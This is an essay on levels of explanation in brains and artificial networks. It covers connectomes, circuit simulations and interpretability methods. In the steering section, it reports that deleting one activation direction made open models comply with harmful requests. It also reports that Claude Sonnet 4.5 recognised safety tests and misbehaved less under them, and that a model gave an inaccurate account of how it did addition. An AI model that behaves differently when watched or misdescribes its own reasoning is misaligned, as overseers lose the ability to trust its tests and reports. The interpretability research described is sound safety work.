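David Barack and John Krakauer described two styles of explanation in *Two views on the cognitive brain* (2021). They named one after Charles Sherrington, the physiologist who studied reflexes. In the Sherringtonian view, particular neurons perform operations on signals and pass them along particular connections, and an explanation should identify those neurons and connections. Barlow's doctrine about single cells is Sherringtonian. They named the other view after John Hopfield, the physicist who in 1982 described a network that stores memories as stable patterns of activity. In the Hopfieldian view, a population of neurons has a space of possible states, such as a ring or a doughnut, and thinking consists of movements within these spaces or transformations between them.

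Barack and Krakauer argued that only the Hopfieldian view can explain cognition, and that it matters less which neurons are involved and how they connect. Research on the sense of direction offers some support for this. In 2019 Rishidev Chaudhuri, Ila Fiete and colleagues found that the joint activity of direction cells in mice forms a ring, which persists during dreaming sleep. Flies and mice have very different brains, but the heading signal in both can be described as a bump moving around a ring. This is a good example of multiple realizability, and the description can ignore most of what distinguishes one neuron from another.

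But the Hopfieldian description of the fly doesn't explain why a right turn moves the bump one way and not the other. That explanation requires the two sets of turning cells and the offset in their connections. Someone who knew only the shape of the activity also couldn't predict what would happen if those cells died. The dopamine signal fits the Hopfieldian view even less well. Researchers could discover it one cell at a time because most of the cells send roughly the same signal, and they later had to measure each cell to find that the cells differ. Which style of explanation works better seems to depend on how the brain does the particular job, and Barack and Krakauer are too quick to rank one above the other for cognition in general.

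### Whether one level must come first

Minsky's advice fits some of these discoveries. Eshel's recordings contained optimistic and pessimistic cells before anyone had a reason to look for them, and a moving spot of light in a fly's brain would have been much harder to interpret without the ring model. But other discoveries came before the theory and gave theorists much of what they went on to explain. Ranck found direction cells before there was a ring model, and Schultz recorded the dopamine signal before Dayan and Montague explained it.

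He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe the levels as constraining each other, and the dopamine work is a good example. Blocking suggested that learning depends on errors, the recordings showed what happens to the error at each moment, and the missing pause after early juice showed that the 1997 account of time was wrong. Analysing the task alone would not have revealed that, because both versions of the model learn to predict juice well.

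These theories were also much narrower than the theory of thinking that Minsky wanted neuroscientists to start with. Each concerns one quantity, expected reward or heading, which an experimenter can control and compare with the activity of cells. A researcher studying how people plan a journey or find a proof has no such quantity, and may need to break the ability into smaller tasks before using recordings to correct a theory of it.

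## Mapping and simulating whole circuits

Researchers who have no theory of how an animal plans or chooses can still map the neurons involved. A connectome is a map of all the neurons and connections in a nervous system, or in part of one. Minsky doubted that anyone could decode such a map without first having an idea of how the system worked. When he said this in 2011, biologists had mapped the whole nervous system of only one animal. They have since made much larger maps, which they can use to test his opinion.

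### The worm with 302 neurons

Brenner told the MIT panel that he had chosen *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, because mapping its 302 neurons was a job that somebody could finish. He said that whenever a scientist models a nervous system, a sceptic asks how they know there isn't another wire running from the big toe up the back, and he wanted to be able to answer that he knew all the wires.

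His group cut worms into very thin slices, photographed each slice under an electron microscope, and followed each fibre by hand from one picture to the next. The computers of the 1960s could not automate this, and the work took about 20 years. Minsky recalled on the panel that he had offered Brenner graduate students who could have programmed a computer to help. Brenner refused because he thought his own students would find Minsky's subject easier and more exciting than theirs.

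John White, Brenner and two colleagues published the map in 1986. It showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and several hundred gap junctions, where current passes directly from one cell to another. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that the map still had a major gap in its coverage of the nerve cord along the worm's belly.

A worm backs away from a touch near its head and moves forward after a touch near its tail. In 1985, before the full wiring map came out, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring to pick out cells that might link the touch-sensitive neurons to the neurons that drive the muscles. They killed some of these cells with a laser and checked which reaction the worm lost.

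But nobody could work out a worm's behaviour from the map alone, partly because a synapse may excite or inhibit the receiving cell, and its appearance doesn't always show which. For example, two neurons that connect to each other could form any of three circuits that look the same on the map. If both connections inhibit, the pair can work like a flip-flop, with one cell on and the other off. If both excite, the cells tend to switch on together. If one excites and the other inhibits, their activity may rise and fall in a cycle.

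### Sending signals through the worm

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how activating one neuron affects others, which anatomy alone doesn't show. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active. In 113 worms held still under a microscope, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded which others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head.

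In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 percent, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. This was more likely if the two were directly connected, but many directly connected pairs passed a statistical test for no effect.

The team also simulated the network, taking the number of synapses from the map and estimating from gene activity whether each connection excites or inhibits. Pairs of neurons for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly. But its predictions of the size of each response were worse than assuming that every pair gives the average response. Even when the team fitted the strength and sign of every mapped connection to the measurements, the agreement was poor. Some signals probably travelled by routes that aren't on the map.

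One such route is the fluid around the cells, through which small proteins called neuropeptides can drift from a neuron to others it doesn't touch. When Randi and colleagues activated a neuron called RID, three types of neuron responded strongly, although RID isn't directly connected to any of them. The shortest indirect paths depended on single synapses that anatomists had found in only one of four worms. In mutants that lack a protein needed for neuropeptide release, the three responses were weak or absent. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, often about as fast as other pairs.

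Minsky's claim that the chemicals are unimportant is therefore wrong for worms as well as for the crab's stomach. It may be less wrong for large brains, where drifting chemicals take longer to arrive and become more dilute.

These worms weren't entirely normal, since they crawled at about a seventh of the usual speed. The poor agreement also depends partly on the simulation's assumptions, such as those about timing. But the measured signals predicted spontaneous activity in other, unstimulated worms better than the anatomy did. Modellers have begun to check their simulations against these measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) compares the measured signals with simulated ones for a core group of neurons that control movement.

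Randi and colleagues activated a worm's neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded, the kind of experiment that Minsky had said might make the worm's wiring diagram useful. They did not need a theory of what worms are trying to do for this. The resulting atlas shows which neurons affect which others, but explaining how a worm finds food also requires knowing what the signals represent.

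### The brain of a fly

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of a female fruit fly, which has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Computers did most of the tracing, and scientists and volunteers around the world corrected the mistakes. The team thinks scepticism about wiring diagrams flourished largely because nobody had the technology to make them, which kept the argument hypothetical.

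On the MIT panel, Brenner had asked whether a second worm with the same genes would have the same wiring, and whether a mouse's synapses would have been different if it had been killed half an hour later. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* partly answers the first question for flies by comparing the new map with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Connections with more than ten synapses were nearly always present in both, but the number of synapses in a connection varied a lot, even within one animal. A map of one fly therefore reliably predicts only the strong connections in other flies. The number of cells can also differ, and one type that flies need for learning was almost twice as common in the new map.

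Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a simulation of about 127,400 neurons. They treated every neuron as the same simple adder, which fires if its inputs raise its voltage 7 millivolts above rest. A synapse raises or lowers the voltage depending on which transmitter the sending cell probably uses. The team adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse. At the value they chose, about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

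In the simulation, activating the neurons that taste sugar made a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fire in every run. When the strengths of the connections were shuffled at random, the motor neuron fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

The team then used light to activate 106 types of cell in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the simulation:

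| Prediction | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| It will lift | 10 | 1 |
| It will not lift | 4 | 91 |

The simulation was right for 95 percent of the cell types, but predicting no movement every time would have been right for 87 percent. Its predictions of movement are better evidence, because ten of the eleven cell types it picked out did lift the proboscis, compared with only 14 of all 106.

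The simulation also predicted that activating a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would make a fly less likely to extend its proboscis to sugar, but would not stop the response to very concentrated sugar. This was surprising because earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to slightly salty food. Both predictions were correct.

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 percent agreed with the experiments. Some of the failures have likely explanations. Every neuron in the simulation is silent until another activates it, so it can't show what happens when one cell shuts off another that is normally active. The simulation also leaves out neuropeptides, and one cell type that it predicted incorrectly appears to use them.

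These results look much better than the worm's, but the test was easier. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a cell would respond or a muscle would move, while Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons. The fly's feeding and grooming circuits are also short, with known sensory cells at one end and known motor or descending cells at the other. The researchers didn't have to give the simulation a task, but they had to know which cells to stimulate and which to watch.

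### Wiring and a task

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a second fly model, which simulates the part of the visual system that detects motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, which the team assembled from earlier maps of small regions. The wiring alone wasn't enough, because the maps didn't show how quickly each type of cell responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse. The team assumed that cells of the same type are alike, which reduced the unknown numbers to 734. Without the wiring, there would have been more than a million unknowns.

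To find the 734 numbers, they trained the model to judge how things move in clips from an animated film, without using any recordings from neurons. They trained 50 versions from different starting points and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, these versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light or dark. They also predicted that two groups of cells, T4 and T5, detect the direction of motion, which physiologists had already found in living flies.

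Lappalainen and colleagues then took away some of the information to see which predictions would suffer:

| What the model had | Prediction of light or dark preference | Prediction of response to direction |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed wiring, signs and the task | good | good |
| Detailed wiring and signs, no task | good | poor |
| The task, but only which types of cell connect | poor | poor |

Researchers learned which connections excite and which inhibit from studies of gene activity, not from the wiring. With that information added, the wiring was enough to predict which cells respond more to light than to dark. Predicting how cells respond to motion also required an assumption about what the circuit is for.

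The wiring and the task together still allowed several solutions. In a living fly, T4c cells respond to upward motion. In the 50 versions, they responded to upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and no particular direction in the rest. All three groups did the film task about equally well, with average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. In the downward versions, two other cell types had exchanged their preferences for light and dark. A physiologist who recorded only from T4c could therefore rule out the wrong versions, which would also correct the predictions for the other two types.

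The model needed a task, which would have pleased Minsky and Marr. But the task alone gave poor predictions of what the cells do, because many networks with different wiring can detect motion. The team could choose a sensible task only because physiologists had studied this pathway for decades. For most of the mouse cortex, nobody knows what task to train a model on.

Sometimes a familiar pattern in the wiring can suggest the task. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, examined six types of cell in the fly's visual system and predicted from their connections that they respond to lines at particular angles. Seung could look for such cells because Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats had shown what input a line detector might need. Physiologists would have to test whether the fly's cells respond this way.

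### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, said it was no use asking for the impossible, such as "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons. Minsky asked for a similar piece of wiring in 1994. The MICrONS project has come close to producing what both men described, as Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) report in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*.

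The project began by recording from about 76,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse while it watched film clips and moving patterns. The team then cut the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices over 12 days, and five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph them. Software traced the cells through the images and matched many of them to the neurons in the recordings. The block contains more than 200,000 cells, including many that aren't neurons, and 524 million synapses. Minsky had guessed that a cubic millimetre would hold a million neurons, which is several times too many for this tissue.

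The block has about the area and depth Minsky wanted, but he also wanted every axon mapped, and that is far from done. The software makes mistakes, and correcting one axon can take 100 to 1,000 edits. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 edits a week. By September 2024 people had checked the axons of 1,433 neurons, some more completely than others. That is less than 2 percent of the roughly 84,000 the team had separated from their neighbours. Many axons also leave the block, so nobody can follow them to their targets.

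The best-known finding is that neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect with each other. Researchers had seen this in small samples, and *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* extends it to different layers and visual areas. To compare so many neurons, the project trained an artificial network to predict how each one responds to any film clip. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* used a network of this kind to relate the neurons' responses to their anatomy. Other studies found that particular types of inhibitory neuron connect to particular types of target.

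These facts about how the cortex is put together are useful and would be hard to get without a map. But they don't explain how a mouse recognises anything, because many different procedures could run on a network in which similar cells connect to each other.

The project's teams were also required to use what they learned to improve AI, according to BrainFacts' *Teasing Out the Mysteries of the Brain to Enhance Artificial Intelligence*. But the main findings Bae and colleagues list in their summary are all about the brain.

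### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 without waiting for a complete map. The project aimed to simulate brain tissue from the bottom up, including the ion channels in each cell. In 2009 he told an audience that it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years.

In 2015 Markram and his colleagues published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. They had measured only a small sample of the cells and connections, and filled in the rest using statistical rules about where the branches of neighbouring cells come close enough to form synapses. The simulation reproduced several patterns of activity from experiments, such as a switch between synchronised and unsynchronised firing when calcium levels changed. But it had no task or body, so it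 produced no behaviour to compare with a rat's. Shiu and colleagues could check their simulation against behaviour, by looking at whether the proboscis moved, even though they used much simpler model neurons.

Markram also led the much larger Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose in 2013 as one of its flagship research programmes. It was planned to cost about a billion euros over ten years, and its best-known goal was to simulate the human brain. Minsky discussed the project that summer at a conference in Toronto, in an interview that Danaylov published as *Marvin Minsky on AI* (2013). According to Chace, in *Human Brain Project*, Minsky gave the project a 98 percent chance of failure because it was mapping connections instead of developing a theory of how brains make minds. He also worried that an expensive failure would bring another "AI winter", a period of years with little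 money for AI research.

Many neuroscientists also objected to the Human Brain Project. In July 2014 more than 150 of them signed an open letter to the European Commission, and several hundred others soon added their names. They criticised the project's management and its narrow aims, particularly after its leaders had removed research on cognition from the core programme, and threatened a boycott unless there was an independent review. In 2015 a mediation committee largely agreed with them, and the project replaced its leadership, including Markram.

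After that, the project focused more on tools that other scientists could use. It ended in 2023, having spent about 600 million euros without simulating a human brain. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform, and models of individual patients' brains that may help surgeons plan epilepsy operations. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

Minsky correctly predicted that the simulation would fail, but its failure doesn't show that his reason was right. Testing whether a complete simulation could think without a theory behind it would require building one, and Markram lacked most of the measurements. *In Silico*, a 2021 commentary, points out that a detailed model of cells may be of little use without realistic connections, and so may a map of connections that leaves out channels, gap junctions and neuromodulation. The AI winter that Minsky feared never came,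 because AI was making rapid progress without simulating brains.

### "A form of insanity"

Near the end of the MIT panel, Brenner made his best-known remark about connectomes, that tracing out all the connections was "a form of insanity". Steven Pinker, the chairman, had asked him how scientists might get from a worm with 302 neurons to a human brain with billions. Brenner reasoned that they would have to go beyond fixed wiring, because a large brain must cope with things evolution could not have prepared it for. Perhaps, he said, genes only determine how to make a baby, and experience does the rest.

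He was talking about large brains that learn, and he had not changed his mind about the worm. He said that nobody can describe every physical event in a camera phone's chip when it takes a picture, and nobody wants to, because people know the principles. He thought biologists should likewise study layers of organisation. Although he had spent 20 years on the first complete wiring diagram, his view was very close to Minsky's.

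Clancy, a neuroscientist, made a similar complaint in Wired. She wrote that researchers who catalogue the details of the brain are "describing the emperor's clothes in the absence of the emperor".

The comparison with the phone leaves out that engineers know the principles of its chips because they designed them. Neuroscientists didn't design the brain, so they have to trace its circuits, as the Visual6502 group traced a chip, and they know less about the parts than that group did.

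Learning isn't a decisive objection to mapping, either. If experience changes the connections, a map made afterwards should contain some record of what the animal learned. Seung has long argued that this makes the connections worth mapping, and in a 2012 book he proposed to map all 100 trillion of them in a human brain, as Cook reports in *Sebastian Seung’s Quest to Map the Human Brain*. But nobody can yet read such a record. Even for the fly, the successful models predict what happens when it tastes sugar or sees something move, not what a particular fly remembers.

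Mapping requires much more data as brains get larger. The MICrONS project's images take up about two petabytes, and a whole mouse brain would take two exabytes, a thousand times as much, according to Nautilus. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of the tissue block that MICrONS imaged. This is a good reason to map small brains first, and to choose circuits whose inputs and outputs researchers already know.

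## Artificial neural networks, where every unit can be inspected

Engineers have a complete wiring diagram of every artificial neural network they build, which nobody will have for a human brain soon. They can read the activity of each unit and the weight of each connection, change any of them, and run the network again on the same input. If researchers can't explain such a network, the reason isn't a lack of data. The best of these networks also do much of what Minsky meant by thinking, so they are a test of his advice about building intelligent machines as well as explaining them.

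Many of the most capable networks are language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. The lists pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, parts called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and units similar to a perceptron's add to each list. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Training begins with random weights. A computer compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the text, changes the weights slightly to make that token more likely, and repeats this for trillions of tokens. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

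### What Minsky expected

Minsky told Discover in 2007 that artificial intelligence had run out of high-level thinkers. By his count, 20,000 or 30,000 people were working on neural networks and 40,000 or 50,000 on statistical prediction. He thought neither group was making much progress, because their systems were fairly simple. He said a neural network can't do logical reasoning because, if it calculates probabilities, "it can't understand what those numbers really mean". He complained that no machine could answer questions about the stories in a first-grade reader. He also wanted more work on analogy, because he guessed that people remember perhaps 50 million little stories and find the five or ten that fit a new situation in some unknown way.

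Minsky's argument about logic goes from what the numbers in a network are like to what the whole network can do, which is the kind of step he warned neuroscientists against. A spreadsheet can add up rent even though no single transistor in the computer can.

Language models now answer questions about children's stories easily, and Griffiths and colleagues cite evidence that they match people at analogies. Mathematics is a harder test of logic. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, working from an existing proof (Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*). That month it also produced a new result on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain zeros of a function connected with prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of the zeros, and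 Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematics library certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They had confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly, compiles, and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 of the proof's modules passed.

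Others besides Minsky have underestimated networks. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

However, Alpöge guided Claude for months, as Marcus (2026) points out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as McBurnett (2026) recalls in *After the heroes*. Other results needed much less guidance. Most of the 377 that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Alpöge also contributed knowledge of mathematics, which didn't require a theory of thinking.

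### Building without a theory of thinking

These results refute Minsky's view that engineers need a theory of thinking before they can build a machine that thinks well. The people who built language models had no such theory, but they did have a precise task, predicting the next token. Solomonoff had also tried to define good prediction, in the work that persuaded Minsky to give up neural networks.

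Engineers also had an advantage that Minsky didn't consider. People wrote most of the training text, so a network could learn from the results of human thinking without anybody explaining how people think. Griffiths and colleagues note that much of this text comes from symbolic systems such as grammar and programming languages. Without this text, engineers might have needed considerably more theory.

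Minsky's belief that intelligence uses many methods has held up better than his belief that people must design them. Lean, a logical system that people designed, catches errors in what a network writes, much as Minsky wanted different representations to make up for each other's weaknesses. But training can also produce several methods inside one network. In 2024, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues found that language models use several separate mechanisms to complete sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Each mechanism adds some support for the right answer, but usually none is enough alone.

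None of this explains how the networks think, and the Riemann proof shows that a result can work without anyone being able to explain it. Computers have checked every line, but the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge first said that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages. He later called this a joke and put the length at 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians are in much the same position as Rochester with his cubic foot of paper. But a proof at least comes in steps, with named definitions and intermediate results, while the weights of the network that wrote it have no such labels.

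### Units with several meanings

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain an artificial network by its internal units, features and circuits. They began as Hubel and Wiesel had with cats, by looking for the inputs that made single units respond. Some units were easy to label. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues described one that responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider", rather like the Halle Berry cell. But one unit in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

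The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than units to represent them with. Suppose a layer has only four units but needs to represent six concepts. It can give each concept its own pair of units:

| Concept | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Piano | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
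| Ship | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A responds to cats, cars and bread, which are unrelated, but a later unit can detect cats by adding the activities of A and B and subtracting those of C and D. The result is 2 for a cat, −2 for a ship and 0 for everything else. If a cat and a car appear together, the activities of A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The cat and car detectors both give 2, and no other detector gives more than 0.

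The scheme fails when a cat and a ship appear together. All four units are then at 1, as they would be for a car in the snow, and every detector outputs 0. The scheme therefore works best when few concepts are present at once and the pairs that would cancel each other rarely appear together.

AI researchers call this arrangement superposition. A layer with thousands of units can represent far more concepts than it has units. Neuroscientists have long known about cells that respond to mixtures of things. According to He and colleagues, neuroscientists think mixed responses help make a population of cells flexible, while interpretability researchers mostly see them as an obstacle.

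Even a clear label for a unit may be wrong. In 2021 researchers found an obvious pattern in the sentences that activated one unit most strongly in BERT, an early language model. When they tried a different collection of sentences, the unit responded most to something else.

Nick Cammarata, who helped develop this kind of research at OpenAI, now thinks that he and his colleagues misread much of the early evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a much-debated essay from October 2026, he blames flaws in InceptionV1's design and weak tools for examining it. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of the units in the last layer, where almost none had made sense before. He thinks the cat and car unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026),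 which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

In the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford objects that the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that people still understand less than 0.01 percent of what goes on inside the best models. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because they measure different things. Each transistor in the 6502 chip is easy to interpret by itself, but that did not show Jonas and Kording how the chip ran Donkey Kong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers' help to clarify its concepts, and that work could start with what it means to "understand" a model.

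### Learned features

If concepts are spread across units, researchers can try to separate them. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to convert a layer's activity into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuild the activity from them. Each feature stands for a fixed pattern of activity. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. It also penalises the sum of the features' values, so that as few as possible are active at once.

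In the four-unit example, the activity for a cat is 1, 1, 0, 0. If every feature's pattern must have length 1, the autoencoder could rebuild this activity from one feature for unit A and another for unit B, with values that sum to 2. It could also use a single feature with the pattern 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 and a value of 1.41. The single feature has a smaller penalty, so training favours a feature for cats.

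In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on one layer of a Claude model. One feature was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. But about two thirds of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

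Autoencoders also miss a lot. In the same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced part of GPT-4's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and the altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and was disappointed. Its members had predicted that detectors made from a few clear features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were worse at finding harmful requests than a simple probe, which is a weighted sum of a layer's activity, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" but work.

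Features have been more useful for finding things that nobody was looking for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of features that show whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. Once researchers know what they want to find, they usually do better by fitting a probe to examples of it. Minsky was therefore right that it helps to know what to look for, but in this case researchers learned some of that from the bottom-up method.

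### Circuits traced through a model

A feature or a probe can show that a model represents something, but not how the model uses it. To find out how, researchers trace circuits, the parts and connections that carry out a procedure. One of the first circuits they found in language models continues repeated text. Suppose the name "Anna Weiss" appears in a story and "Anna" appears again later. An attention head in an early layer has already marked each token with the token before it, so "Weiss" is marked as following "Anna". At the second "Anna", a head in a later layer attends to the token with that mark and raises the probability of "Weiss". Researchers reached this explanation, which is at Marr's middle level, by working up from the parts of very small models.

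In 2023, Nanda and several colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, then worked out the complete procedure it uses. They noticed regular waves in the weights and discovered that the network turns numbers into angles, as a clock face does with 12 in place of 113. On a clock, eight hours is 240 degrees and seven hours is 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the hand points to 3.

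Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use a different procedure for this kind of addition but give the same answers. A psychologist who saw only the answers could not have told the two kinds of network apart. Churchland and Sejnowski had made this argument for studying neurons, and it clearly holds in this case.

Large models are much harder to interpret. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained features to replace the model's units and calculated, for one prompt at a time, how much each active feature contributed to later ones. They then checked the results by changing features in the real model. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Texas were active at intermediate steps. When the team replaced these with features for California,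 the model answered "Sacramento".

For 36 + 59, the researchers found two routes working in parallel. One estimated the answer's rough size, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that its last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1. This explanation was no more reliable than those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. Unlike recordings of cells that fire for addition, the trace shows a procedure, which could also explain particular mistakes.

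Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also doesn't explain how attention heads select which parts of the text to draw information from, so it can't explain tasks in which that selection is the main thing to understand. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding a group of components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the team changed the task's format slightly, those components explained less of what the model did.

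If a researcher lesions a model by removing one part, later layers sometimes make up for the loss, even without further training. A lesion with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the part was unimportant, a problem neurologists will recognise from brain lesions.

### Directions in a whole layer

Researchers using representation engineering look for patterns across an entire layer instead of tracing separate parts. Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the approach under this name in 2023. According to He and colleagues, it was inspired by the Hopfieldian view in neuroscience, in which the states of a whole population matter more than individual cells.

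Suppose a layer of a model has four units. Their average activity is 3, 1, 2, 0 when the model is told to answer honestly and 1, 1, 2, 2 when it is told to lie. The difference, 2, 0, 0, −2, is a direction in the space of possible activity. To test a new answer, a researcher multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. Activity of 3, 2, 1, 1 gives 6 − 2 = 4, which is closer to the honest pattern, while 1, 2, 1, 3 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is closer to the lying pattern. Engineers can also add the direction to the activity or subtract it, which they call steering, and this can change what the model does.

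Steering can be very effective. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction from each of 13 openly available models made them comply with harmful requests that they normally refused. In 2025 Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose measured rate of misbehaviour in existing safety tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests. The company's researchers obtained a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Autoencoders, which had been worked on for years, did no better.

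The 8 percent is hard to interpret, because a model with altered activity might misbehave for reasons unrelated to recognising tests. Nanda and colleagues say that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty. The steering also didn't explain how Claude recognises a test. Similarly, Liu and Ramirez used light to bring back a mouse's fear without knowing what any of the cells represented.

### The dispute over where to start

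Hendrycks thinks most of the work on units and circuits is a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that a large model is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists study without tracing every molecule. They list a decade of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, and recommend starting from higher-level patterns, as representation engineering does.

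They also note that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. They argue that if a paragraph could describe what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same job, and that a short description would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This reasoning holds for some tasks but not others. Nanda's small network has more than 200,000 weights, yet a few sentences about clocks explain how it adds. There is presumably no such summary of how a network tells whether a photograph contains a pedestrian. But researchers don't have to explain a whole model, just as someone can fix a budget without explaining the whole spreadsheet program. The point about unusual cases also counts against representation engineering, since a single direction for honesty is an even shorter description than a circuit.

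Hendrycks and Hiscott use "top-down" differently from Minsky. Minsky wanted a theory of how thinking works before anybody looked at the parts. Representation engineers need only a word such as "honesty" and some examples of it, and they derive the rest from the network's activity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the study of mechanisms in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract, and that a good account of a network must be causal and open to refutation. The small addition network fits this view well, but a model that writes proofs may not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a practical reason for extracting these explanations. AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but people often can't understand the patterns it finds, so biologists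 learn little from them.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind took a middle position. The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering of a large network still feels far out of reach, and that they now judge each method by whether it helps with a task they can measure. One commenter objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories in advance. That is a good reason to let some people do basic research, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular method is working.

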